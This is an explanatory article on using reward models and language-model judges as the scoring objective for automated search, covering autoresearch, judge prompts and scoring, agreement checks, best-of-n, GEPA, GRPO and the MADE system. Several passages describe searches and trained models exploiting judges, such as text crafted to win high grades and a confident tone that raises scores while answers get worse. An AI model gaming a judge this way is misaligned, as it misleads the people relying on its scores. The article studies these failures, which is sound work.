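# Language-model judges and reward models as objectives for automated search

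## Automated search, its objective, and what a learned judge changes

Automated search is a procedure that repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and keeps or builds on the best, without a person choosing each step. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can generate and test, such as a group of settings, a prompt, a program, a model-training recipe or a piece of text. The objective is the whole procedure that turns a candidate into the number the search maximizes or minimizes. Machine learning engineers have relied on automated search for many years and call it AutoML, short for automated machine learning.

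Hyperparameter search is the most familiar form of automated search. When a neural network trains, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Hyperparameters are the settings that this algorithm does not adjust and that must be chosen before training, such as the number of layers and how large a step each adjustment takes (the learning rate). Theory rarely yields good values for them, so an engineer specifies a permitted range for each, and a program repeatedly picks a value for every setting, trains a model with those values, measures the model and records the result.

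Search methods differ mainly in how they choose which settings to try next. Random search draws settings at random from their ranges, without using earlier results. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides the trials so far into a better and a worse group, estimates each group's density across the ranges, and proposes values that are common among the better trials and rare among the worse. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, samples candidates from a normal distribution over the settings, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the samples that scored well.

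Neural architecture search runs the same loop over the design of the network. Each candidate specifies the network's layers and how they connect, and the score is typically the network's accuracy after training. This overlaps with hyperparameter search, since both can set the number of layers. In both, the score is the only information the search receives about its goal.

### A hand-coded metric: autoresearch

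In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a compact version of the loop in which a language model makes the proposals. Only three files matter, according to Karpathy (2026). The first holds the data preparation and evaluation code and is labelled "do not modify". The second holds the model and its training loop, and an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) may change anything in it. The third holds plain-English instructions, which the human user writes and revises. The agent edits the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes of clock time, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

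The number that decides is validation bits per byte. The freshly trained model reads text that it did not train on and assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens and *B* bytes,

val_bpb = −(1/*B*) · Σ log₂ *p*(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i*−1), summed over *i* = 1 to *N*.

A model gets a low bits-per-byte value when it gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte, so a value near 1 means the model's predictions could in principle compress the text to about an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

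This is a hand-coded metric, an objective that somebody has written as an explicit formula or program that anyone can read. The objective also includes the five-minute limit, the graphics processor and the particular validation text. Karpathy notes that the search finds the best model for one's own machine within that time, so results from different machines are not comparable. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) turned autoresearch into a test bed for search methods. They assigned a score of 100, far worse than any valid result, to every run that crashed because it exhausted the processor's memory. That rule is also part of the objective, and it turned out to matter a good deal.

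A hand-coded metric can also be a proxy for something else. Few people want a language model that has trained for only five minutes, but they do want to know whether the changes found that way improve larger models. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. By Karpathy's figure, the same 20 changes sped up training by 11% on a larger, though still fairly small, model. The proxy therefore worked in this case, at least over a modest increase in size. Karpathy drew the sweeping conclusion that an agent swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a substitute that is.

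Some critics told him that he had rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy answered, in remarks that Kahn quotes, that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison bears on part of this dispute. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training file, set a range for each (4 to 24 layers, for example), and gave nine search methods 24 hours of training time apiece, with three repetitions. Every method began from Karpathy's own configuration, which scores about 0.991. Six of the results:

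| What proposes the candidates | What it may change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs that exhausted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
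| Centaur using Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Centaur, a hybrid the researchers designed, did best. In Centaur, CMA-ES passes its internal state to a language model on about 30% of trials, and the language model may override its proposal. Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that the code-editing agent falls short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the spread between repetitions. With three repetitions, I would call it a tie.

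Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the ranking is current only as of early 2026. None of the nine methods is a neural architecture search of the kind Karpathy dismissed, although the 14 settings include the number of layers and the attention pattern. The objective stayed the same throughout. Replacing TPE with Claude changes what proposes the candidates, but the same evaluation code still scores them.

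### Replacing the formula with a model's rating

A company could use the same loop to find a better standing instruction for an assistant that answers customers' questions. A program proposes an instruction, the assistant answers 200 stored questions under it, something scores the answers, and the program keeps the instruction that scores best. The scoring is difficult because bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, which has little to do with whether an answer helped the customer. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, the clarity of an explanation or the promise of a research idea. People can judge these qualities, but a search that tries 100 instructions overnight would need 20,000 judgements.

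A learned judge is a trained model whose output serves as the score. It may be a reward model, which is a network trained on comparisons between outputs to give each output a single number, or a language-model judge, which is a language model instructed in words to grade an output or choose between two. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, count language-model judges among the standard building blocks of frontier models. Much of the appeal of learned judges is that, even for qualities that have no formula, they can help meet Karpathy's condition that the metric be efficient to evaluate.

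A frozen judge is one whose weights do not change while the search runs. Like the bits-per-byte code, it takes in a candidate's results and returns a number. The proxy score is the score that the search optimises, and the gold score is the score given by the standard that the proxy stands in for. In the customer-service example, the proxy score is the judge's average rating, and the gold score might be the average rating that customers would give.

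Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A measure may closely track what it stands for in ordinary cases, but optimisation favours cases where the measure is high, whatever the reason.

The law also applies to hand-coded metrics. A change that helps a model in its first five minutes of training may not help after five weeks. But an engineer can read a hand-coded metric's formula and time limit and work out where problems are likely to arise. A learned judge gets its standard from examples, and the resulting rule isn't written down anywhere. When the judge rates candidates unlike those examples, it is extrapolating, and a search that runs long enough is quite likely to produce such candidates.

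Suppose the customer-service judge gives some credit for a confident tone because the better answers in its training data tended to sound confident. The search may then settle on an instruction that makes the assistant sound certain about everything, including refund rules it gets wrong. This raises the proxy score but leaves customers worse off. The confident tone is an exploit, which is a feature of a candidate that raises the judge's score without raising the quality the judge was meant to measure. Freezing the judge keeps the search from altering the judge's weights, but it does not remove the exploit, because the same mistake stays in the judge throughout the search.

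### Proposals to stop AI from improving AI

The choice of objective is relevant to policy because automated search is one way AI systems come to improve AI systems. Most proposed restrictions are motivated by worries about recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Autoresearch does not fit that definition, as Kahn observed, because the agent tunes a different, much smaller model. But Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to run such loops at scale, with agents tuning small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger ones.

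One argument for exempting ordinary AutoML from a ban is that people set its objective. In a TPE run, for example, an engineer chooses validation loss as the metric, writes the code that computes it, and can read that code afterwards. This argument is reasonable when the metric is hand-coded. It is harder to assess when the score comes from a learned judge, because people choose the judge but training determines much of what it rewards.

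In their classification of self-improving systems, Weston and Foerster list five things that a system might learn to change: its parameters, training data, objective, architecture and overall code. In classic training, only the parameters change. In self-rewarding systems, where a model generates and applies its own feedback, the objective also changes. They place neural architecture search, together with automated "AI scientist" systems, in a category where the objective can change too. An ordinary architecture search keeps its objective fixed, so this placement reflects the breadth of the category more than the method itself.

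*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The plan would forbid AI systems from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", but would allow help such as writing trivial functions or correcting typos.

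A critic soon objected that the boundary between major and minor help is too vague to base a rule on, and gave hyperparameter search as an example. The critic would consider writing a hyperparameter search function trivial and therefore permitted, but the rule's wording doesn't settle the question. Many programmers already have an AI assistant draft a function and then edit the draft. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its contribution becomes major. The critic expected the rule to be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and expected laboratories to push hard for the weak reading.

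In the discussion under the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, its authors argued that the measure leaves most innocuous software untouched because it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by humans. A commenter replied that the rule would still be onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system use weights found by gradient descent.

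Human programmers wrote TPE and CMA-ES, so under this definition a TPE search that minimises bits per byte has no found system steering it. The language model in autoresearch is a found system, and so is any learned judge, because the weights of both come out of optimisation. A TPE search with a reward model as its objective would therefore have a found system doing the scoring, though the reply leaves open whether scoring is a major role.

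ControlAI's later campaign uses broader wording. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* summarises policy briefs that would prohibit "superintelligence precursors such as automated AI research", but the summary gives no definition that settles whether this covers hyperparameter search.

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes another approach. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research:

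- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, where these would improve the models' capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use
- distributed or decentralised training methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware
- research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning
- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

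A division of the treaty's agency would then classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. States would have to monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review. They could not conduct Banned research and would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it.

These categories depend on what the research would achieve, not on whether a person, TPE or a language model came up with the improvement. A search that found a way to train frontier models 11% faster would fall under the first category even if people had written every line of its objective.

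Article VIII, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, and the announcement and executive summary of *A Narrow Path* do not mention fixed objectives or learned judges. Someone would therefore have to make the case for exempting searches in which people have fixed the target. Under the treaty, they would make it to the same division, which has the power to interpret and modify the categories and to answer researchers' questions about their boundaries.

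## How reward models and language-model judges turn an output into a score

### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks which of two answers is better. The annotator is usually a person, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that it can also be a carefully prompted language model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, and the reward model picked the better answer in each of the 300,000 pairs.

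The next step turns these verdicts into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that item *a* beats item *b* with probability *p*_a / (*p*_a + *p*_b). Writing each strength as e^*r* gives the usual form:

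P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_a − *r*_b)))

The reward *r* can be any number, positive or negative. If two outputs have equal rewards, the annotator has a 50% chance of preferring *a*. That chance rises to 73% if *a*'s reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

To get a network that produces *r*, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. Only this last-token output is used. Training runs both answers of a pair through the network and computes a loss, −log P(chosen answer preferred). If the chosen answer gets 2.3 and the rejected one 1.3, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training changes the weights to reduce the average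 loss, and pairs that the network ranks wrongly produce the largest corrections. After training, the network can score a single answer to a prompt without comparing it to another.

That number has no meaning by itself. Adding 5 to every reward turns 2.3 and 1.3 into 7.3 and 6.3, but the gap, the probability and the loss all stay the same. A reward of zero is therefore not neutral, and 7.3 is not necessarily good. Because each comparison pairs two answers to the *same* prompt, the network can also add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. These constants don't affect the search for a better customer-service instruction as long as every instruction is tested on the same 200 questions, since each question's constant then counts equally for all of them. If one instruction were tested on Monday's questions and another on Tuesday's, comparing their averages could be misleading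 because the constants might differ.

The size of a reward gap is meaningful only relative to how noisy the annotators are. Aouad and colleagues divide the gap by a noise scale in their version of the model. With a gap of 1, an annotator prefers the higher-reward output 73% of the time if the scale is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 2. When they drew 300,000 labels at random from the model with a scale of 1, 33.6% differed from the ones a noiseless annotator would have given. Even a judge that knew the true rewards exactly would therefore have matched only about two thirds of those labels.

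The standard loss also doesn't account for how much better the winner was. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin for strong preferences in Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. Other reward models give more than one number per answer. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. With either, someone must choose how to combine the numbers into one score, such as by taking the average or the lowest.

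### Instructing a language model to grade

A language-model judge can work without any training of its own, although developers often fine-tune one. They write a template, a fixed text with gaps into which a program inserts the user's request and the output under judgement. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide such a prompt into four components:

- the task description, which explains the job and the required reply format
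- the request and the response to it
- the rubric, which describes in words what earns each grade
- optionally, a reference answer with its own grade, usually full marks

In pointwise grading, the judge sees one output and grades it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a template in which the grade is a whole number from 0 to 9. Its rules put precise execution of the request first, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. The judge must also treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor quality, a rule the researchers added because models in their preliminary runs had learned to write such text.

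In pairwise grading, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. In a widely copied template from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or C, where C is a tie. The template also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, which are both known to sway such verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues' pairwise template does not allow ties.

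Pairwise verdicts have to be converted into scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this by generating eight answers to each prompt and giving each answer its win rate against the other seven. Eight answers need only eight pointwise gradings but form 28 pairs, and training with the pairwise judge took roughly six times as long. Win rates are also relative to the group, so if all eight answers improve equally, their scores stay the same. To see whether their model was improving, the researchers had to compare its answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

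Judges may also reason in writing before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of a judge based on Qwen3-8B to reason at different lengths, and measured how well each agreed with a much larger model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the version that wrote 43 tokens on average reached 0.80, the one that wrote 200 reached 0.86, and the one that wrote 982 reached 0.89. Longer reasoning takes more computing power, since the judge must reason about every output. In their training runs, half of the machines only hosted the judge.

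The last component is the parser, ordinary code that finds the verdict in the judge's reply and turns it into a number. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, define it as a deterministic function from the record of the judge's work to either a score or a choice among candidates. The parser needs a rule for replies that contain no usable verdict. After the first stage of training, between 5% and 10% of replies from Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. A second stage brought this below 1%.

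The rule for scoring unreadable judge replies can easily determine the outcome of a search. If an instruction averages 7 out of 9 on the customer-service questions and 5% of the judge's replies are unreadable, counting those as zero lowers the average to 6.65, while skipping them leaves it at 7. Ferreira and colleagues used the same type of rule when they penalized crashed autoresearch runs.

### Expected scores

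Whole-number grades are coarse. Many candidates will tie, and a small improvement usually leaves the grade where it was. But a language model doesn't produce a grade directly. It first assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore used the expected score,

*s* = Σ *x* · *p*(*x*),

where *x* runs over the permitted grades and *p*(*x*) is the judge's probability for each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two invented answers illustrate the difference:

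| | *p*(6) | *p*(7) | *p*(8) | Most likely grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.7 |

If outputs A and B have the same most likely grade but A has the higher expected score, a search that receives only the most likely grade cannot separate them. A search that uses expected scores keeps A, and it can also build on changes that shift the grade probabilities by a few percentage points. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) similarly computes a score from probabilities, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It describes a sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of that score.

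The evidence mostly favours expected scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean grade consistently beat the most likely grade, whether the judge rated outputs singly, in pairs or in lists. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many inconsistencies between scores and comparisons to the information lost when only a single grade is kept. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually did better across several judges and datasets. It found no range of grades that worked best everywhere, so the choice between 1 to 5 and 0 to 9 still has to be made by testing.

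When a judge writes out its reasoning before grading, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one grade, so the expected score adds little. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that removing the reasoning often improved results, while Liu, Yu and colleagues found that off-the-shelf Qwen3 judges generally did better with it. The two studies used different models and tasks, and I would not draw a general rule from either. The expected score also averages only over the grades that could follow one piece of reasoning, not over the different reasoning the judge might have written on another attempt.

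A finer signal is not necessarily more accurate. If a confident tone slightly shifts a judge's probabilities, the whole-number grade will often stay the same, but the expected score will change and pass the effect on to the search.

### What the objective consists of

With a learned judge, the objective includes a good deal more than the model:

- **Weights:** those of the judge itself.
- **Template:** the wording, the order of its parts and the labels for the grades.
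- **Rubric and reference answer:** the description of what each grade requires, and the model answer if there is one.
- **Decoding settings:** how the software picks tokens, and how long the reply may be. A common choice is temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran their judges at 0.7 during training, so the same frozen judge could grade the same answer differently on two occasions.
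- **Comparison output:** in pairwise grading, the opponent that a candidate has to beat.
- **Parser:** the code that extracts the verdict, including its rule for unreadable replies.
- **Combination rule:** the arithmetic that merges grades from several criteria or test questions.

Changing any of these changes the target, even if the weights stay frozen. Li and colleagues measured the effect of changing the prompt. They had judges grade 2,780 responses from the BiGGen Bench benchmark on a scale of 1 to 5, then altered one feature of the prompt, had the judges grade the same responses again, and counted how many grades changed. The temperature was 0 throughout.

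| Change to the prompt | Grades changed, GPT-4o | Grades changed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Letters replace the numbers 1 to 5 | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals replace the numbers 1 to 5 | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Prompt includes a full-mark reference answer | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the changes were small, and reversing the rubric moved GPT-4o's grades by 0.29 points on average. The rank correlation with human grades rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58, so the two prompts are about equally good by that measure. But they produce different grades for nearly a quarter of the responses, so a search that keeps the top-scoring candidate could well pick a different winner under each prompt.

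The rule for combining grades can matter just as much. Suppose one answer gets 9 for clarity, 9 for tone and 3 for accuracy, and another gets 7, 7 and 6. The first wins if the score is the average (7.0 against 6.7), but the second wins if the score is the lowest grade. The objective includes even more in Chen and colleagues' judge, which can consult checklists and run code while it grades. They put all of these resources under version control and froze them before testing.

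### How developers check a judge

The simplest check on a judge is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge and a human give the same verdict. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B agreed with a human in 99 of 100 cases. The task was easy because the prompt contained the expected answer and the judge only had to decide whether a response matched it.

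Agreement rates can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a human and a judge each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

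Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two graders, missing grades and numerical scales. On a numerical scale it typically squares the differences, so grades of 2 and 8 add 36 times as much disagreement as grades of 7 and 8. Liu, Yu and colleagues used alpha to measure how closely a Qwen3-14B judge agreed with another model, gpt-oss-120b, on 738 test examples. The off-the-shelf judge without reasoning had an alpha of 0.42. Rubrics written separately for each request raised this to 0.61, fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.88, and the two together raised it to 0.90. These figures don't show how well either model matches people.

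Li and colleagues compared judges with people. GPT-4.1's grades had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.64 with human grades on two benchmarks, using a full-mark reference answer and a majority vote over three gradings. Rank correlation ignores constant errors. A judge that scores every answer one point above the human grade would still have a rank correlation of 1, but its alpha would be lower.

Reward-model benchmarks test whether a judge scores an answer known to be better above worse ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%, and the best general-purpose model prompted as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%. In mathematics, however, Gemini led by 90% to 78%. The leading models date from 2025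 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones. In the factuality section, answers were labeled accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed on the label.

A reward model that scores high on one benchmark can score poorly on another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 led the original RewardBench when the model was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Its developers had removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts, so leaked questions probably don't explain its lead. But on the hard portion of RM-Bench, the same model got 49.3%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. In the comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the best current model, a later Skywork release, gets 93.5% on that portion and 96.0% overall.

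All these tests use outputs that nobody optimised against the judge being tested. The answers in RewardBench 2 came from 20 language models and some human writers, and Liu, Yu and colleagues drew their test examples from the same collection as the judge's training data. A judge that overrates confident answers can score very well on such a test if the confident answers in it are usually right. Liu, Yu and colleagues warn that agreement measured this way did not accurately reflect how useful their judges were in training.

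Malik and colleagues came closer to testing judges under optimisation. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks. However, choosing among 16 answers is a very short search, and the benchmark was only a rough guide to how well the reward models worked for training a language model.

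## How search procedures use a judge's score

The simplest way to search with a judge is best-of-*n* selection, which Malik and colleagues used when they had reward models pick the best of 16 answers. A program generates *n* candidates independently, the judge scores each one, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The scores do not affect how other candidates are generated. Search pressure grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

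Choosing the answer with the highest grade favours answers that were graded too generously as well as good ones. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the judge's grades scatter randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 16 grades will be about 0.9 too high on average, and the highest of 150 about 1.3 too high. Grading the winner again and using only the new grade removes this inflation, because the new grade's random error is independent of the first. Regrading doesn't remove errors that recur every time, such as extra credit for a confident tone.

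### Evolving candidates and rewriting prompts

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, discards the low scorers, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the survivors. The score therefore affects later candidates too. If a confident tone helps a candidate survive the first round, the candidates made from it start with that tone, and some will sound even more confident.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a search over prompts that ran for 30 generations with a population of 10. With each prompt, gpt-4o-mini summarised dialogues or simplified sentences, and a fixed formula scored the results. A learned judge could replace that formula.

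Evolutionary search doesn't always justify the tokens it uses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that a run can take tens of thousands of calls to a language model, and that independent sampling can often match the result with a fraction of the tokens. A fair test of an evolutionary method should therefore compare it with best-of-*n* using the same number of tokens.

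Automatic prompt rewriting gives the proposing model more than a score to work with. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a version that would treat the customer-service assistant as follows:

1. GEPA picks an instruction from its pool and runs the assistant under it on a small batch of questions.
2. A feedback function scores each answer and adds text, such as an error message or the parts of a rubric that the answer failed.
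3. A language model reads the instruction, the record of the assistant's work, the scores and the text, works out which parts of the instruction caused the failures, and writes a new version.
4. GEPA tries the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, the version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation questions.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the instruction with the best validation average.

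GEPA does not always pick the instruction with the best average in step 1, since that can trap the search in one line of revisions. It looks for instructions that hold the top score on at least one validation question. Take three instructions and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Instruction B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Instruction C | 6 | 7 | 6 |

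GEPA drops C because B does at least as well on every question and better on question 2. A leads on one question and B on two, so GEPA picks A a third of the time and B the rest. This preserves variety but makes single grades important, because A could become the parent of new instructions even if the judge gave it the 9 by mistake.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the answers. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the training code compares each score with the rest of the group:

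*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and answers with a negative *A* less probable. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences between rewards. Rewards of 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5 give *A* values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03. If four answers are equally good and the judge scores the confident ones very slightly higher, training pushes the model towards confidence as strongly as it would towards a real improvement in quality.

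Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. GEPA scored 6% higher on average and needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts (scored attempts at a task) than GRPO, which used 24,000. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the richer information in language. However, GEPA edits prompts while GRPO adjusts weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of written feedback.

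### What a search can learn about its judge

| Procedure | What it changes | What it receives from the judge | What it carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | Nothing, it only selects | Scores | Nothing |
| Evolutionary search | A population of candidates | Scores, sometimes criticism | The survivors |
| Prompt rewriting | The wording of a prompt | Scores and usually criticism | Prompts containing earlier lessons |
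| Reinforcement learning | A model's weights | Scores | The adjusted weights |

Best-of-*n* finds an exploit only if one of its candidates happens to contain it. Reinforcement learning uses no written criticism, but over thousands of scored answers it can fit a model to quite subtle preferences of the judge. Searches that use written criticism can find exploits much faster. If the judge writes that an answer "hedges about the refund deadline", the rewriting model can add an instruction never to hedge about deadlines, which introduces the confident-tone exploit in a single edit. The same comment would be useful if the assistant had the deadline and was needlessly vague.

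A judge's criticism can also be less reliable than its scores. *JET* (2026) first runs an evolutionary search over judges, rewriting their code and prompts to reduce the average error between their scores and a trusted evaluator's. It then freezes the best judge and uses it to guide a second evolutionary search, over agent programs. The first search optimizes only the judge's scores. The judge may also write diagnostics for the proposing model, but these are not checked against labels at that stage.

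Developers can also apply prompt rewriting to the judge. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA and four other methods to revise a judge's prompt so that the judge's grades stay close to human ratings as conversations change. By default, the system considers a revision six times over 500 conversation turns. Revising the prompt changes the objective without changing the model's weights.

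### MADE: evolution with a judge as the only measure

Evolutionary systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs against a hand-coded metric. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, asked whether evolution still works when the only measure of fitness comes from a language-model judge. They recognised that candidates might adapt to the judge's biases instead of improving. Their system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), is designed to limit this by never asking the judge for an overall opinion.

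A language model first splits the user's instruction into requirements that a judge can mark yes or no. For a chart, "Is this chart good?" becomes a list of questions such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. A second model, the creator, then writes four candidates. If a candidate is code, MADE runs it and eliminates it if it produces no output. The judge marks each of the *k* requirements 1 or 0 and describes in words what is missing. Fitness is the share of requirements met:

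*g* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_k) / *k*

MADE copies the best candidate unchanged into the next round and takes the top half of the population as parents. The creator model revises each parent using the criticism that parent received, and the revisions fill the remaining places. The search ends when a candidate meets every requirement or after three rounds. The creator was gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, and the judge was the stronger gpt-4o.

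Splitting the instruction into a list of narrow questions makes consistent answers easier, and people can read the list. But a language model writes the list, and any requirement it leaves out has no effect on fitness. The average also weights all requirements equally, so a chart with the right title and the wrong data can score the same as one with the right data and no title.

The best-known result comes from DevAI, a benchmark of software projects whose requirements depend on one another. In the first row, a requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met.

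| | GPT-Pilot | MADE, best of first four | MADE, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 39.9% | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Whole tasks solved | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Average cost | $3.92 | $0.07 | $0.28 |

MADE reached 48.5% with best-of-4 selection alone and 61.9% after three rounds of evolution, a gain of 13.4 points. The improvement of over 50% that Zhao and colleagues describe is relative to GPT-Pilot, the strongest of three baselines, which reached 39.9%.

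Meanwhile, the share of tasks solved completely fell. If the set had 55 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the number solved fell from two to one, which is too small a change to show a real decline. Still, the search did not make MADE better at finishing projects. The search's fitness measure gives no bonus for meeting the last requirement, so going from four of six requirements to five counts as much as going from five to six.

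On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests instructions with many constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 72% for a single gpt-4.1-nano answer to 95% with selection and revision, so the gain combines the effects of both. Extra length can't explain the gain, because the average answer shrank from 2,025 characters to 1,987.

### Who graded MADE

The judge that guided the search also gave the final scores on two of the four benchmarks. Its average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, which tests abilities such as planning and reasoning, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on MatPlotBench, where it compares charts with reference images. Both are proxy scores, so they would also have risen if the search had found ways to exploit the judge.

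Zhao and colleagues do not say who or what graded the DevAI and InfoBench results. This matters especially for InfoBench, because the search stops once the judge marks every requirement as met. If the same judge also did the final grading against the same requirements, the 95% would largely measure how often the search met its stopping condition. None of the four results includes human ratings.

When the judge repeatedly graded the same charts at a high temperature, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated grades agree perfectly, was 0.895. With noise added to the images, it was 0.933. These results are good evidence against random error, but a judge that always gives extra credit for the same irrelevant feature would also do well on this test.

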